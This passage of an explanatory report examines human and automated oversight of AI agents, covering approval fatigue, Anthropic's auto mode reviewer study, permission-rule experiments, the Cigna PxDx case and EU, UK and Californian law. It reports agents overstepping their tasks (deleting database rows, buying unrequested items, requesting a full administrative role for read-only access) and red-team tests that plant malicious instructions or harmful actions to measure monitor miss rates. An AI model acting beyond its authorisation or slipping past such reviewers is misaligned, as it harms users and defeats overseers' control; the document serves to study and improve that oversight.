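
Between them, the software and the testers stopped 943 dangerous commands. Adding the testers to the software would therefore raise the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, or one extra catch for every 176 dangerous commands. In the council's worked example, an improvement of that size would prevent losses averaging about six cents per payment, while each human review costs €3.

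The testers also did worse on the commands that the software missed. They stopped six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, but would have stopped about 16 if they had caught the same share of these as of all commands. Six is a small number, but the result suggests that some commands are hard for both people and software. An organisation that adds a person to catch what the software misses should check whether people can do so.

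Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat. This is the best direct evidence of approval fatigue in people who oversee agents, and it supports the assumption in Turan's simulation that reviewers get worse as requests accumulate. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, since people who click quickly may reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Fatigue is also only part of the problem, because testers who had seen few prompts still approved about 83% of dangerous commands.

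### How far the result extends

The testers had no code of their own at risk, and people may read more carefully when a mistake would delete their work. The dangerous commands were also planted and clearly dangerous, so the 89% may differ from the rate at which auto mode recognises Claude's own mistakes. Both people and software would probably catch fewer commands if the danger were subtler.

The most serious gap is that Anthropic gives no matching figure for wrongful blocks. Software that blocked every command would score 100% on this test but be useless. When dangerous commands are rare, even a low rate of wrongful blocks can produce more wrongful blocks than correct ones. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, and the software stopped 89% of those but also blocked 1% of safe commands, it would make about 11 wrongful blocks for each correct one. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto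 mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one block, but that figure does not separate wrongful blocks from justified ones.

Anthropic also designed the study, sells the product and used the result to justify a new default setting. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, agreed that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval but asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's findings. He pointed out that the software still missed 11% of the commands, and he would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

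Despite these limits, software probably catches obviously dangerous commands more often than people who are clicking through prompts, because test conditions alone cannot easily explain a gap of 75 percentage points. The experiment is much weaker evidence about unclear cases, or about an officer who approves ten large payments a day rather than hundreds of small commands.

### Evidence from real use

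Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. A perfect reviewer might approve just as many if most commands were routine, so the rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Users' settings are more informative. By June 2026, about half of command-line users had written a rule to pre-approve some shell commands. Many of these rules were broad enough to approve every Python program, which in practice allows almost anything.

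Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 reports of file misuse and found that human review was a factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. It had a model grade how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

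The comparison has a selection problem because it covers only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, ten of which caused serious harm. If the safety systems flagged those ten and 150 others under manual approval, the rate of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3%. If they flagged the ten and 390 others under auto mode, the rate would be 2.5%. Auto mode would look much safer even though both modes were equally dangerous. Users also choose their own mode, and those who choose auto mode may give the agent different work. The result agrees with the experiment but adds little evidence for its finding.

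Anthropic asked two outside firms to test auto mode against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted harmful actions into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the software, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs planted malicious instructions in material that agents would read, making ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode.

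That second result is weak evidence about the reviewer. Even with permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so auto mode had few left to stop. The same tests give better evidence for OpenAI's automated reviewer. Attacks on an OpenAI model succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% of the time with the reviewer. The attacks were developed against an older Claude model, and an attacker who could practise on the current ones might do better.

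### Rules that users write in advance

If people make bad decisions during a task, they might do better by setting rules before it starts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the user's tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

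One group approved or denied every action. A second group saw only the actions a model referred to them. The third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Who decided | Average prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked | Overreaching actions approved when the user saw a prompt |
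|---|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| A model, then the user | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| The user's rules, then the user | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

The rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most decisions until the agent was about to act. Users approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. A "never" rule for private data would have blocked two overreaching actions and no necessary ones, but only ten of the 35 people chose it. Participants still felt highly in control under all three arrangements.

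The second group's results matter most for automated review. The model referred all seven overreaching actions to the user, but users then approved them 46% of the time. Bad actions can therefore still go ahead when software correctly flags them but leaves the decision to a person.

However, approving an action that goes beyond the task is not always a mistake. The agent acts for the user, who may decide that $12 for travel insurance is a good idea. In the rules group, everyone who saw a request to call the airport and confirm the flight approved it. The day was also simulated, so participants weren't risking real messages or money. Yan assigned some late recruits directly to the rules group rather than at random. The difference between the rules group and the second group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

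In Yan's study, people who decided on every action themselves blocked 60% of the overreach, whereas Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The two figures are not directly comparable because the participants and tasks differed, but reviewers had an easier job in Yan's study. They saw 18 requests in plain language, more than a third of which they should have questioned. Poor detection may therefore depend as much on the number, wording and mix of requests as on the reviewers.

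### What programmers say about their own habits

Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

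Reviewers probably overstate how carefully they read. They may sincerely believe what they report, just as Dissanayake's participants were confident about code with defects in it. Still, the survey shows that programmers sensibly focus more on riskier requests. About 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at unexpected requests. This helps them catch requests that look dangerous, but not a harmful command that resembles the harmless ones around it or a fraudulent invoice that looks like all the others.

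### The case for automated reviewers

The time a person has for review does not grow with the number of agents. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and a person spends ten seconds on each, review takes about half an hour. Ten such agents need more than five and a half hours, and ten seconds is too short to understand a complicated command. People usually end up approving requests without reading them or switching the prompts off. The realistic alternative to an automated reviewer is therefore often no review at all, so even an imperfect automated check is an improvement.

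An organisation can also test software in ways it cannot test an officer. The council could run 5,000 old invoices through an automated reviewer overnight, count the bad invoices it missed and the good ones it blocked, change its instructions and run the test again. Apollo's work with Anthropic followed that pattern.

Software can also catch mistakes that a busy person might miss. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode detected that the role went far beyond the request. A person who saw only the role's technical name might easily have approved it.

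### The case against replacing people

An automated reviewer may miss the same problems as the agent. If the same company trained both models on similar data, a forged letter that gets past the agent may get past the reviewer too. Auto mode reduces this risk by hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewer, but that does not change the reviewer's training. Anthropic's experiment could not measure the problem, because people had planted the dangerous commands. A better test would count how many of an agent's real mistakes the reviewer stops.

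Automated reviewers also do worse when the right answer depends on what the user meant. Yan cites an independent test in which automated permission systems missed some overreaching actions after deliberately ambiguous requests. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), another independent comparison, found that two automated reviewers blocked harmful commands no more often than harmless ones that closely resembled them. People in the hiring experiment failed in the same way, rejecting good and bad advice equally often. A buyer should therefore ask for the rate of wrongful blocks as well as the detection rate.

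Automated reviewers can also repeat a mistake on a larger scale than human reviewers. Two tired officers will probably miss different invoices, but a fraudster who finds wording that gets past an automated reviewer can try it on every council that uses the same product.

Finally, a model cannot be held accountable for what it allows, since it cannot lose its job or face a disciplinary hearing. This is a good reason to keep a named person responsible for the arrangement, but a weak one for having a person approve each action. Dissanayake and colleagues argue that leaving final approval to users does not make them meaningfully responsible, because they may have the formal duty without understanding enough to carry it out. An officer who approves 300 payments a day would take the blame for errors that almost nobody in that position would catch.

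Mitchell and colleagues would rather support reviewers than remove them, by designing agents around what people need to pay attention and stay skilled. Their point is a fair objection to Anthropic's comparison, which measures its software against people using an ordinary permission prompt rather than people with a well-designed task. But better prompts would not give reviewers more time.

The evidence supports using software as the main reviewer for frequent actions whose dangers are easy to recognise, but not removing people from rare, high-stakes or ambiguous decisions, where automated reviewers are weakest and a person may have time to investigate. In late October 2026 Anthropic began to make auto mode the default in most Claude apps, although its published results cover only Claude Code. An organisation that relies on auto mode for office work is assuming that its ability to detect destructive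 commands extends to misleading emails and false invoices.

### The work that remains for people

Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers who use agents oversee them in at least four ways. They set limits beforehand, plan the task with the agent, monitor it as it runs and review the result. Approving individual actions is only a small part of this work. If the council handed those approvals to software, its officers would still decide what the agent may do and which actions the software should refuse.

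They would also handle cases the software cannot settle. When a supplier asks to change its bank details, an officer can call the number already on file and ask someone who knows whether the request is genuine. The call provides evidence from outside the agent's records, which looking at the same screen again would not.

Someone also has to check the automated reviewer, and the council would then face Bainbridge's problem again. Suppose 0.5% of proposed payments are wrong and the software stops 89% of those. About one in 1,800 of the payments it allows would then be wrong. An officer who audited 100 of them at random each month would find no errors in about 19 months out of 20, and might conclude that the software never fails.

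Officers could learn more by testing the software with invoices they know to be false and counting how many it stops. They would also need to include genuine invoices to count how many it wrongly blocks. The false ones would have to resemble real fraud, so the council would still need staff who know how suppliers bill and how fraudsters imitate them.

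## What makes a human review meaningful?

An officer who knows how fraudsters imitate suppliers may still miss a false invoice if the approval screen leaves out the bank account or if 300 other payments are waiting. Laws and company policies often call for "meaningful" or "effective" human oversight, and the laws set their own tests for it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat the two words as synonyms. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that.

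### Four conditions for the reviewer

In their account, a reviewer is effective only if all four of these conditions hold:

- Causal power: the reviewer can change what the system does or what follows from it.
- Epistemic access: the reviewer knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would prevent it.
- Self-control: the reviewer can choose any of the available actions and carry it out.
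- Fitting intentions: the reviewer wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone else affected.

The council's officer has no causal power if the "reject" button only files a comment while the payment goes out. Sterz and colleagues call such controls pseudo-options. The power an overseer needs depends on the job. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button, but someone overseeing software that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking.

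A reviewer doesn't need complete knowledge. The officer needs to know the order total, the account number and roughly what a boiler repair costs, but not how the model works.

Self-control includes the ability to keep paying attention. Sterz and colleagues imagine a person overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Even a conscientious person can't oversee the fleet effectively under those conditions, so the employer has to change the job. A fast decision can still be self-controlled, as when a worker presses the stop button just before a robot would hit someone.

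Conflicting duties probably undermine a reviewer's good intentions more often than malice does. Suppose a manager has to keep hiring fair and also invite only the best candidates. If correcting an unfair ranking means inviting people who look weaker on paper, the manager has a reason to leave the ranking unchanged. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions, but says more satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

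On this account, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, but having one's name on an approval is not enough. People seem to feel this too. In an experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who did, and saw a weaker link between their actions and a drone crash.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately do not specify how much of each condition is enough, because that varies with the setting. The council can use their list to identify what to look for in a review, but the list does not include a minimum standard.

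### Control without a person at the button

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) start from autonomous weapons. They propose two necessary conditions for a whole system, including its software, operators and designers, to be under human control.

One is tracking, which requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Good results alone don't prove tracking. In one of their examples, a program sorted photographs of wolves and huskies correctly by looking for snow in the background, so it would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf. Similarly, an agent that spotted false invoices by their spelling mistakes would pay a false invoice that had none. To test for tracking, the council has to ask what the agent would have done if the facts had been different.

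The other is tracing, which requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects. That person need not be present when the system acts. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink.

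Tracing fails if different people hold the two kinds of understanding. Suppose the vendor knows that the council's agent cannot recognise a forged letter, but assumes that an officer checks every letter. The officer accepts responsibility for the payments but believes that the agent detects forgeries. Nobody has the risk under control, even if everyone acts in good faith. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers and military commanders.

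The two accounts can lead to different conclusions about an agent that pays small invoices at night while nobody watches. An officer asleep at home does not meet the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for a reviewer. But the payments could still be under meaningful human control if the agent's limits reflect the council's reasons and the finance director who set those limits understands what the agent can do.

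The two accounts also treat bad intentions differently. Suppose a corrupt finance director sets up the agent to pay a friend's company. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, the agent is under meaningful human control even though the payments are fraudulent, because it tracks the director's reasons and the scheme traces back to the director. They accept this result, and their own example is a commander who carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon he knows cannot comply with the laws of war. For Sterz and colleagues, the director's oversight is ineffective because the director's intentions do not fit the role. Their conditions are more useful for judging whether a review is likely to prevent harm, while tracing is more useful for finding who should answer for the system.

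### 1.2 seconds per claim

A dispute over Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, shows how the accounts apply to a real review. Cigna's PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") process is much simpler than an AI agent. Software compares the code for a test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. If the codes match, Cigna pays. Otherwise the claim goes to a staff doctor, called a medical director, who signs the denial.

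In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one former doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

The 1.2-second figure comes from internal company documents that the reporters saw. It also appears, as an allegation, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), a ruling in a proposed class action by patients. The judge found that PxDx was not used to review the insurance claims of three of the six plaintiffs. According to Courthouse News, the judge allowed some of the other legal claims about PxDx to proceed because Cigna's terms call for a doctor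 to evaluate the need for care. The parties were still gathering evidence in August 2026, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), so the court had not yet decided whether the allegation is true.

Cigna (2023) said that the media had misrepresented PxDx, a process for paying doctors faster for about 50 relatively low-cost procedures. Cigna says that the review happens after treatment, so it doesn't deny anyone care. The software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. Doctors can appeal a denied claim or resubmit it with an updated code, and Cigna says its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. In court, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

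Much of this reply is not about how carefully the doctors reviewed claims. The 94% figure covers claims that the software paid by itself, while the complaint concerns the rest. Cigna says that medical directors review claims whose codes don't match. But according to the law firm Reed Smith's analysis of the ruling, Cigna itself asserted that the directors adopted the recommendations without reviewing any underlying records.

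If that is right, the review failed the knowledge condition. Nobody can judge a patient's need for a test without the file, and 1.2 seconds is too short to read one. A denial needed a doctor's signature, so the doctors did have formal power and were in the loop by the do-nothing test. They probably lacked self-control in Sterz and colleagues' sense, since a doctor who decided to read every file could not have done so. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months, and spending two minutes on each would have taken about 4,000 hours.

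The doctors' intentions are harder to judge. Cigna sent them monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. Even if nobody rewarded them for denying claims, pressure to work fast encourages denials when denying is quickest.

By contrast, the tracing condition seems to be met. The executives behind PxDx understood how it worked, and one former executive told ProPublica that they had asked the company's lawyers about it because it might be in a legal grey zone. Moral responsibility would then lie mainly with the executives, not the doctors who signed the letters.

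Whether PxDx met the tracking condition depends on whose reasons count. It followed Cigna's coverage policy but could miss a patient's particular circumstances. In one case, a doctor suspected that a man with bone pain lacked vitamin D, and a $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay for the test and rejected his first appeal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer sided with the patient seven months after the test.

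Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so a low number of appeals would be weak evidence of the quality of the reviews.

### How to measure a review

The approval rate is easy to collect but proves little. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 requests are bad and the officer refuses 30. The approval rate is 97%, the same as among Claude Code users. The officer may have refused exactly the 30 bad requests, or may have refused 30 good ones and let every bad one through. In general, if a share p of requests is bad, and the reviewer stops a share d of the bad ones and wrongly refuses a share w of the good ones, then

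approval rate = 1 − p × d − (1 − p) × w

The council wants to know d, but it usually doesn't know p or w either, so the approval rate alone cannot provide the answer.

Planting known errors measures d directly. If the officer catches 80 of 100 planted false invoices, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% interval of roughly 71% to 87%. The interval contains every value of d that satisfies

|0.80 − d| ≤ 1.96 × √(d × (1 − d) / 100)

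If the officer caught 16 of only 20, the interval would run from 58% to 92%. In the council's worked example, review breaks even at a detection rate of 30%, and both results are well above that. The smaller test would be enough if the council only wanted to know whether review at least breaks even.

Planted errors can make a reviewer look better than they normally are, because people catch more errors when errors are common. The council's 3,000 monthly payments include about 15 wrong ones. Adding 100 false invoices in one month would raise the share of bad payments from 0.5% to nearly 4%. Adding ten a month would distort the result less, but it would take ten months to plant all 100. The software also has to block every planted payment that the officer approves, or the test would cost the council money.

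For routine auditing, IMDA suggests watching override rates, response times and reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm. Each can mislead, and reviewers can game each one:

| What to watch | What it may signal, according to IMDA | How it can mislead | How a reviewer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often reviewers reject or change an action | A low rate may mean rubber-stamping | The agent may simply make few mistakes | Refuse a few harmless requests |
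| How long reviewers take | A short time may mean fatigue or automation bias | Easy requests take little time | Leave a request open before approving it |
| Reviewers who differ from the norm | Compromised oversight | The unusual reviewer may be the only careful one | Copy colleagues' decisions |

Response times are more useful for identifying bad reviews than for confirming good ones. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, but a time of two minutes shows only that the file was open. Averages also hide variation. A doctor who spent two minutes on one claim in every 100 and no time on the other 99 would also average 1.2 seconds per claim.

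Comparisons between reviewers are fairer if the software assigns requests at random, so that nobody gets all the difficult ones. Even then, the council has to find out why a reviewer's results differ from the others', since a Cigna doctor who read every file would have looked unusually slow.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviewers take longer over more complex requests and whether they disagree with the agent less as the months pass. They warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to evaluate staff. They also warn that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target (Goodhart's law). For reviewers who miss planted errors, they suggest a break, a change of task or retraining. Reviewers would have less reason to game a test if failing it led to a break than if it could keep them from being promoted.

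### Does overseeing agents erode the skills it needs?

Mitchell and colleagues are concerned about loss of skill as well as tiredness at the end of a session. They expect people who oversee agents to lose skills, as Bainbridge described in plant operators, because they get less practice at looking for evidence and questioning an answer. Newcomers may never develop those skills. Reviewers also take shortcuts. For example, experienced developers have assumed that an agent will do what its plan says, and that code is correct if it passes its tests.

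Parts of this argument have stronger evidence than the whole. Some of the studies that Mitchell and colleagues cite are about students who rely on chatbots or people who write essays with AI, not people who review an agent's work for months. Whether a reviewer is tired or has lost a skill also matters, because a break may restore an officer's attention but will not restore the ability to recognise a normal heating bill.

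Mitchell and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. The first is that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. This shows that careless use of an agent is more dangerous, but not that people cannot learn to be careful. The second reason, that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up, is more persuasive, because a habit that suits this year's agent may be wrong for next year's.

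### Remedies, tested and untested

One remedy is deliberate friction, which makes reviewers think before they approve. The officer might record a decision about an invoice before seeing the agent's, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" Sterz and colleagues cite a 2021 experimental paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos as finding that making people think about a case before deciding partly counters the influence of an AI's suggestion. Doing so also made people less accepting of the system. The research concerned AI advice, so the effect may differ when people approve an agent's actions.

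Rotation moves people between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy of how the division of tasks affects people's monitoring of automated systems. That study long predates today's agents, and Mitchell and colleagues give no figure for how much rotation would help the people who oversee agents.

Regular practice without AI is meant to keep reviewers competent at the work. For example, the council's officer could match 50 invoices by hand each month. Mitchell and colleagues give no test result showing how much practice is enough. Training people on a system's mistakes has more direct support. Sterz and colleagues cite 2008 research by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey to support the claim that such training can help people spot these errors later.

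The proposal to separate the reviewer from anyone who gains by approval rests on reasoning about incentives, and Mitchell and colleagues cite no trial of it with agents. The council could apply it by not tying the officer's performance targets to the number of invoices the agent pays. It is harder to apply when people oversee their own agents. For example, a programmer who wants a feature finished by Friday also decides whether the agent's next command is safe.

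Mitchell and colleagues label two of their monitoring ideas as new. The first is to check whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise, and the second is to check whether the agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as reviewers tire. They expect their remedies to work better together and call for research to evaluate them.

### The price of friction

Friction slows review, and people who find review tedious may switch it off, as many Claude Code users have done. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

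In the worked example, suppose a 30-second pause costs 25 cents of the officer's time per payment and raises the detection rate from 80% to 90%. The net benefit of review then rises from €5.00 to €5.75 per payment. But if the pause annoys officers so much that they let more than about 13% of payments through without review, the council would be better off without the pause.

An employer can lock the setting so that staff cannot switch review off, though the maker of a consumer product may be reluctant to do so. Officers could still type "ok" in every box that asks for a reason. They would probably do this less often, and the council would lose less time, if it limited the pause to changes of bank details and large payments.

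Reviewers can also be swayed by which decision takes more effort. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who have to file a report whenever they override a system may avoid overriding it. If the council requires a written reason for refusing a payment but not for approving one, a busy officer with a slight doubt will probably approve it.

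## What do laws and regulators require?

A council officer who approves an AI agent's payments without reading them may cost the council money. If the officer also approves, unread, the agent's proposal to stop hiring a self-employed painter, the council may break the law as well. In the EU, the rule most likely to apply is Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers automated decisions and has applied since 2018. The better-known oversight duties in the EU's AI Act do not apply until December 2027.

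### What the AI Act asks of overseers

Most of the AI Act's requirements apply to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, or if its intended use falls within one of eight listed areas, such as education, employment and law enforcement. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists examples such as software for scoring exams, assessing credit and sorting job applications.

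Article 14 is addressed to providers, the companies that build these systems. They must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system must enable its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
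- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

None of this requires prior approval. By the do-nothing test, an agent under supervised autonomy could comply, as long as its overseer can stop it in time.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as software matching a face in a crowd to a name. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This is human-in-the-loop review, since no action can follow without their approval. EU or national lawmakers can waive the requirement for a second person in police, migration, border and asylum work if they consider the check disproportionate, although a wrong match in these areas can lead to someone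 being detained.

Two reviewers help most when their errors are independent. If each stops a share d of false matches, together they stop 1 − (1 − d)². Two reviewers who each stop 80% would together stop 96%, while two who each stop 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, would stop only about 25%. Real pairs would probably do worse, because both see the same photograph and know the software has already flagged a match.

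The Act requires providers only to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, and awareness may not change what people do. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's hiring experiment were warned about the biased model, but its grades still influenced them. A regulator would also struggle to prove that automation bias caused a particular approval, because it would have to show what the officer would have decided without the agent's suggestion.

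Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to "natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. A natural person is a human being, so neither a vendor nor a model can fill the role. An officer who knows the work and may refuse any payment arguably still lacks the necessary support if 300 requests are waiting. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. They must tell people when a system in one of the listed areas makes or helps make decisions about them.

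Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find a gap between the two articles. Providers must build in oversight measures or specify them for the deployer, but on their reading the deployer doesn't have to carry out the specified measures. That reading may be too narrow, because Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use and leaves them free to organise their own resources for "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". The drafters evidently expected deployers to implement these measures, and a court might read Article 26 that way.

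Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a high-risk use stays high-risk no matter how much people take part in it, according to the law blog Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). Article 14, which requires effective human oversight, applies only to high-risk systems. If adding a reviewer took a system out of that class, a vendor could escape the requirement by promising oversight of any quality.

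### New dates and unfinished standards

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. Days before that date, the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The new date for the listed uses is 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

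The omnibus cites missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. If a provider follows a harmonised standard that the EU has published in its Official Journal, its system is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. Without standards, each provider has to work out for itself what "effectively overseen" means. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's researchers keep up to date.

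DIN, the German standards body, issued the draft standard on human oversight in Germany in August 2026 as part 3 of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and took public comments until 7 October. The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Approval before each action has no category of its own, which is consistent with an article that mostly does not require it. Other headings cover the time available to react, overloaded overseers, cases where a person cannot technically intervene in real time, and testing for automation bias. If the final standard requires such tests, providers who rely on it will have to test for the bias as well as warn people about it.

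The guidelines are also unfinished. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) explain which systems are high-risk, and the Commission plans separate guidelines on what providers and deployers of those systems must do. The public could comment on the draft until 23 June 2026, and there is no formal timetable for adoption, according to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. For now, a council looking for practical advice on oversight could start with the *Human oversight guideline* (2025), which AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, wrote for use until the standards arrive.

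The omnibus also weakened a duty on every provider and deployer. They originally had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but under the new text they only have to take measures to support that understanding. The stricter duty for overseers of high-risk systems remains. From December 2027, the council could therefore meet the general duty by running a course for its staff, but anyone overseeing a high-risk system would need to be competent to do so.

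### When a decision is "solely" automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) regulates decisions rather than systems. It gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. Refusing someone a loan or a job normally has such an effect, but choosing which advertisement to show them normally does not.

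An organisation may make such a decision automatically only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

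A decision still counts as "solely" automated if a person merely clicks "approve" at the end of the process, according to guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Oversight must be more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated. The drivers were self-employed and lost access to work, as the painter would.

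In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice considered how the law applies when one organisation calculates a score that another uses to make a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a poor score for a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had reached the score, it gave only a general outline and said that the lender had made the decision.

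The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice was concerned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the lender that makes the formal decision cannot explain the score, and the agency that could explain it would owe the applicant nothing under Article 22.

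The ruling addresses which act counts as the decision but does not specify how much human review is enough. If an agent's advice is nearly always right, a careful officer will nearly always follow it, which looks the same from outside as following it blindly. An organisation in that position therefore needs evidence of what its reviewers examined.

### The British and Californian tests

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on these decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can specify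 by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

California's privacy agency has written the most detailed test. Its rules cover technology that replaces a person's decision-making or substantially replaces it, and businesses that use such technology for significant decisions have to comply from January 2027. A business escapes them if a human reviewer is properly involved, which depends on three conditions:

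| Law | When the rule applies | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The decision is "based solely on automated processing" | The article gives no definition. The authorities' guidelines call for authority and competence to change the decision, and consideration of all relevant data |
| UK Act of 2025 | There is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision" | The Act gives no list of tasks, but the extent of profiling must be considered |
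| California's privacy rules | A business uses the output to decide "without human involvement" | Know how to interpret and use the output; review and analyse it along with other relevant information; have authority to make or change the decision |

Suppose the agent gives the painter a fraud risk score of 82 out of 100 and recommends barring him. The officer knows what the score means and has the power to refuse, but clicks "approve" after five seconds. This review fails the second Californian condition because the officer analysed nothing beyond the score, and it would probably fail the other two tests. If the officer instead reads the disputed invoices, telephones the painter and then agrees with the agent, the review should pass all three.

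The case is harder when an officer spends ten minutes on each file but has followed the agent's last 200 recommendations. In California, the officer's analysis counts if it is genuine. In the EU, a challenger could cite the SCHUFA ruling and argue that the council draws so strongly on the score that the score is effectively the decision.

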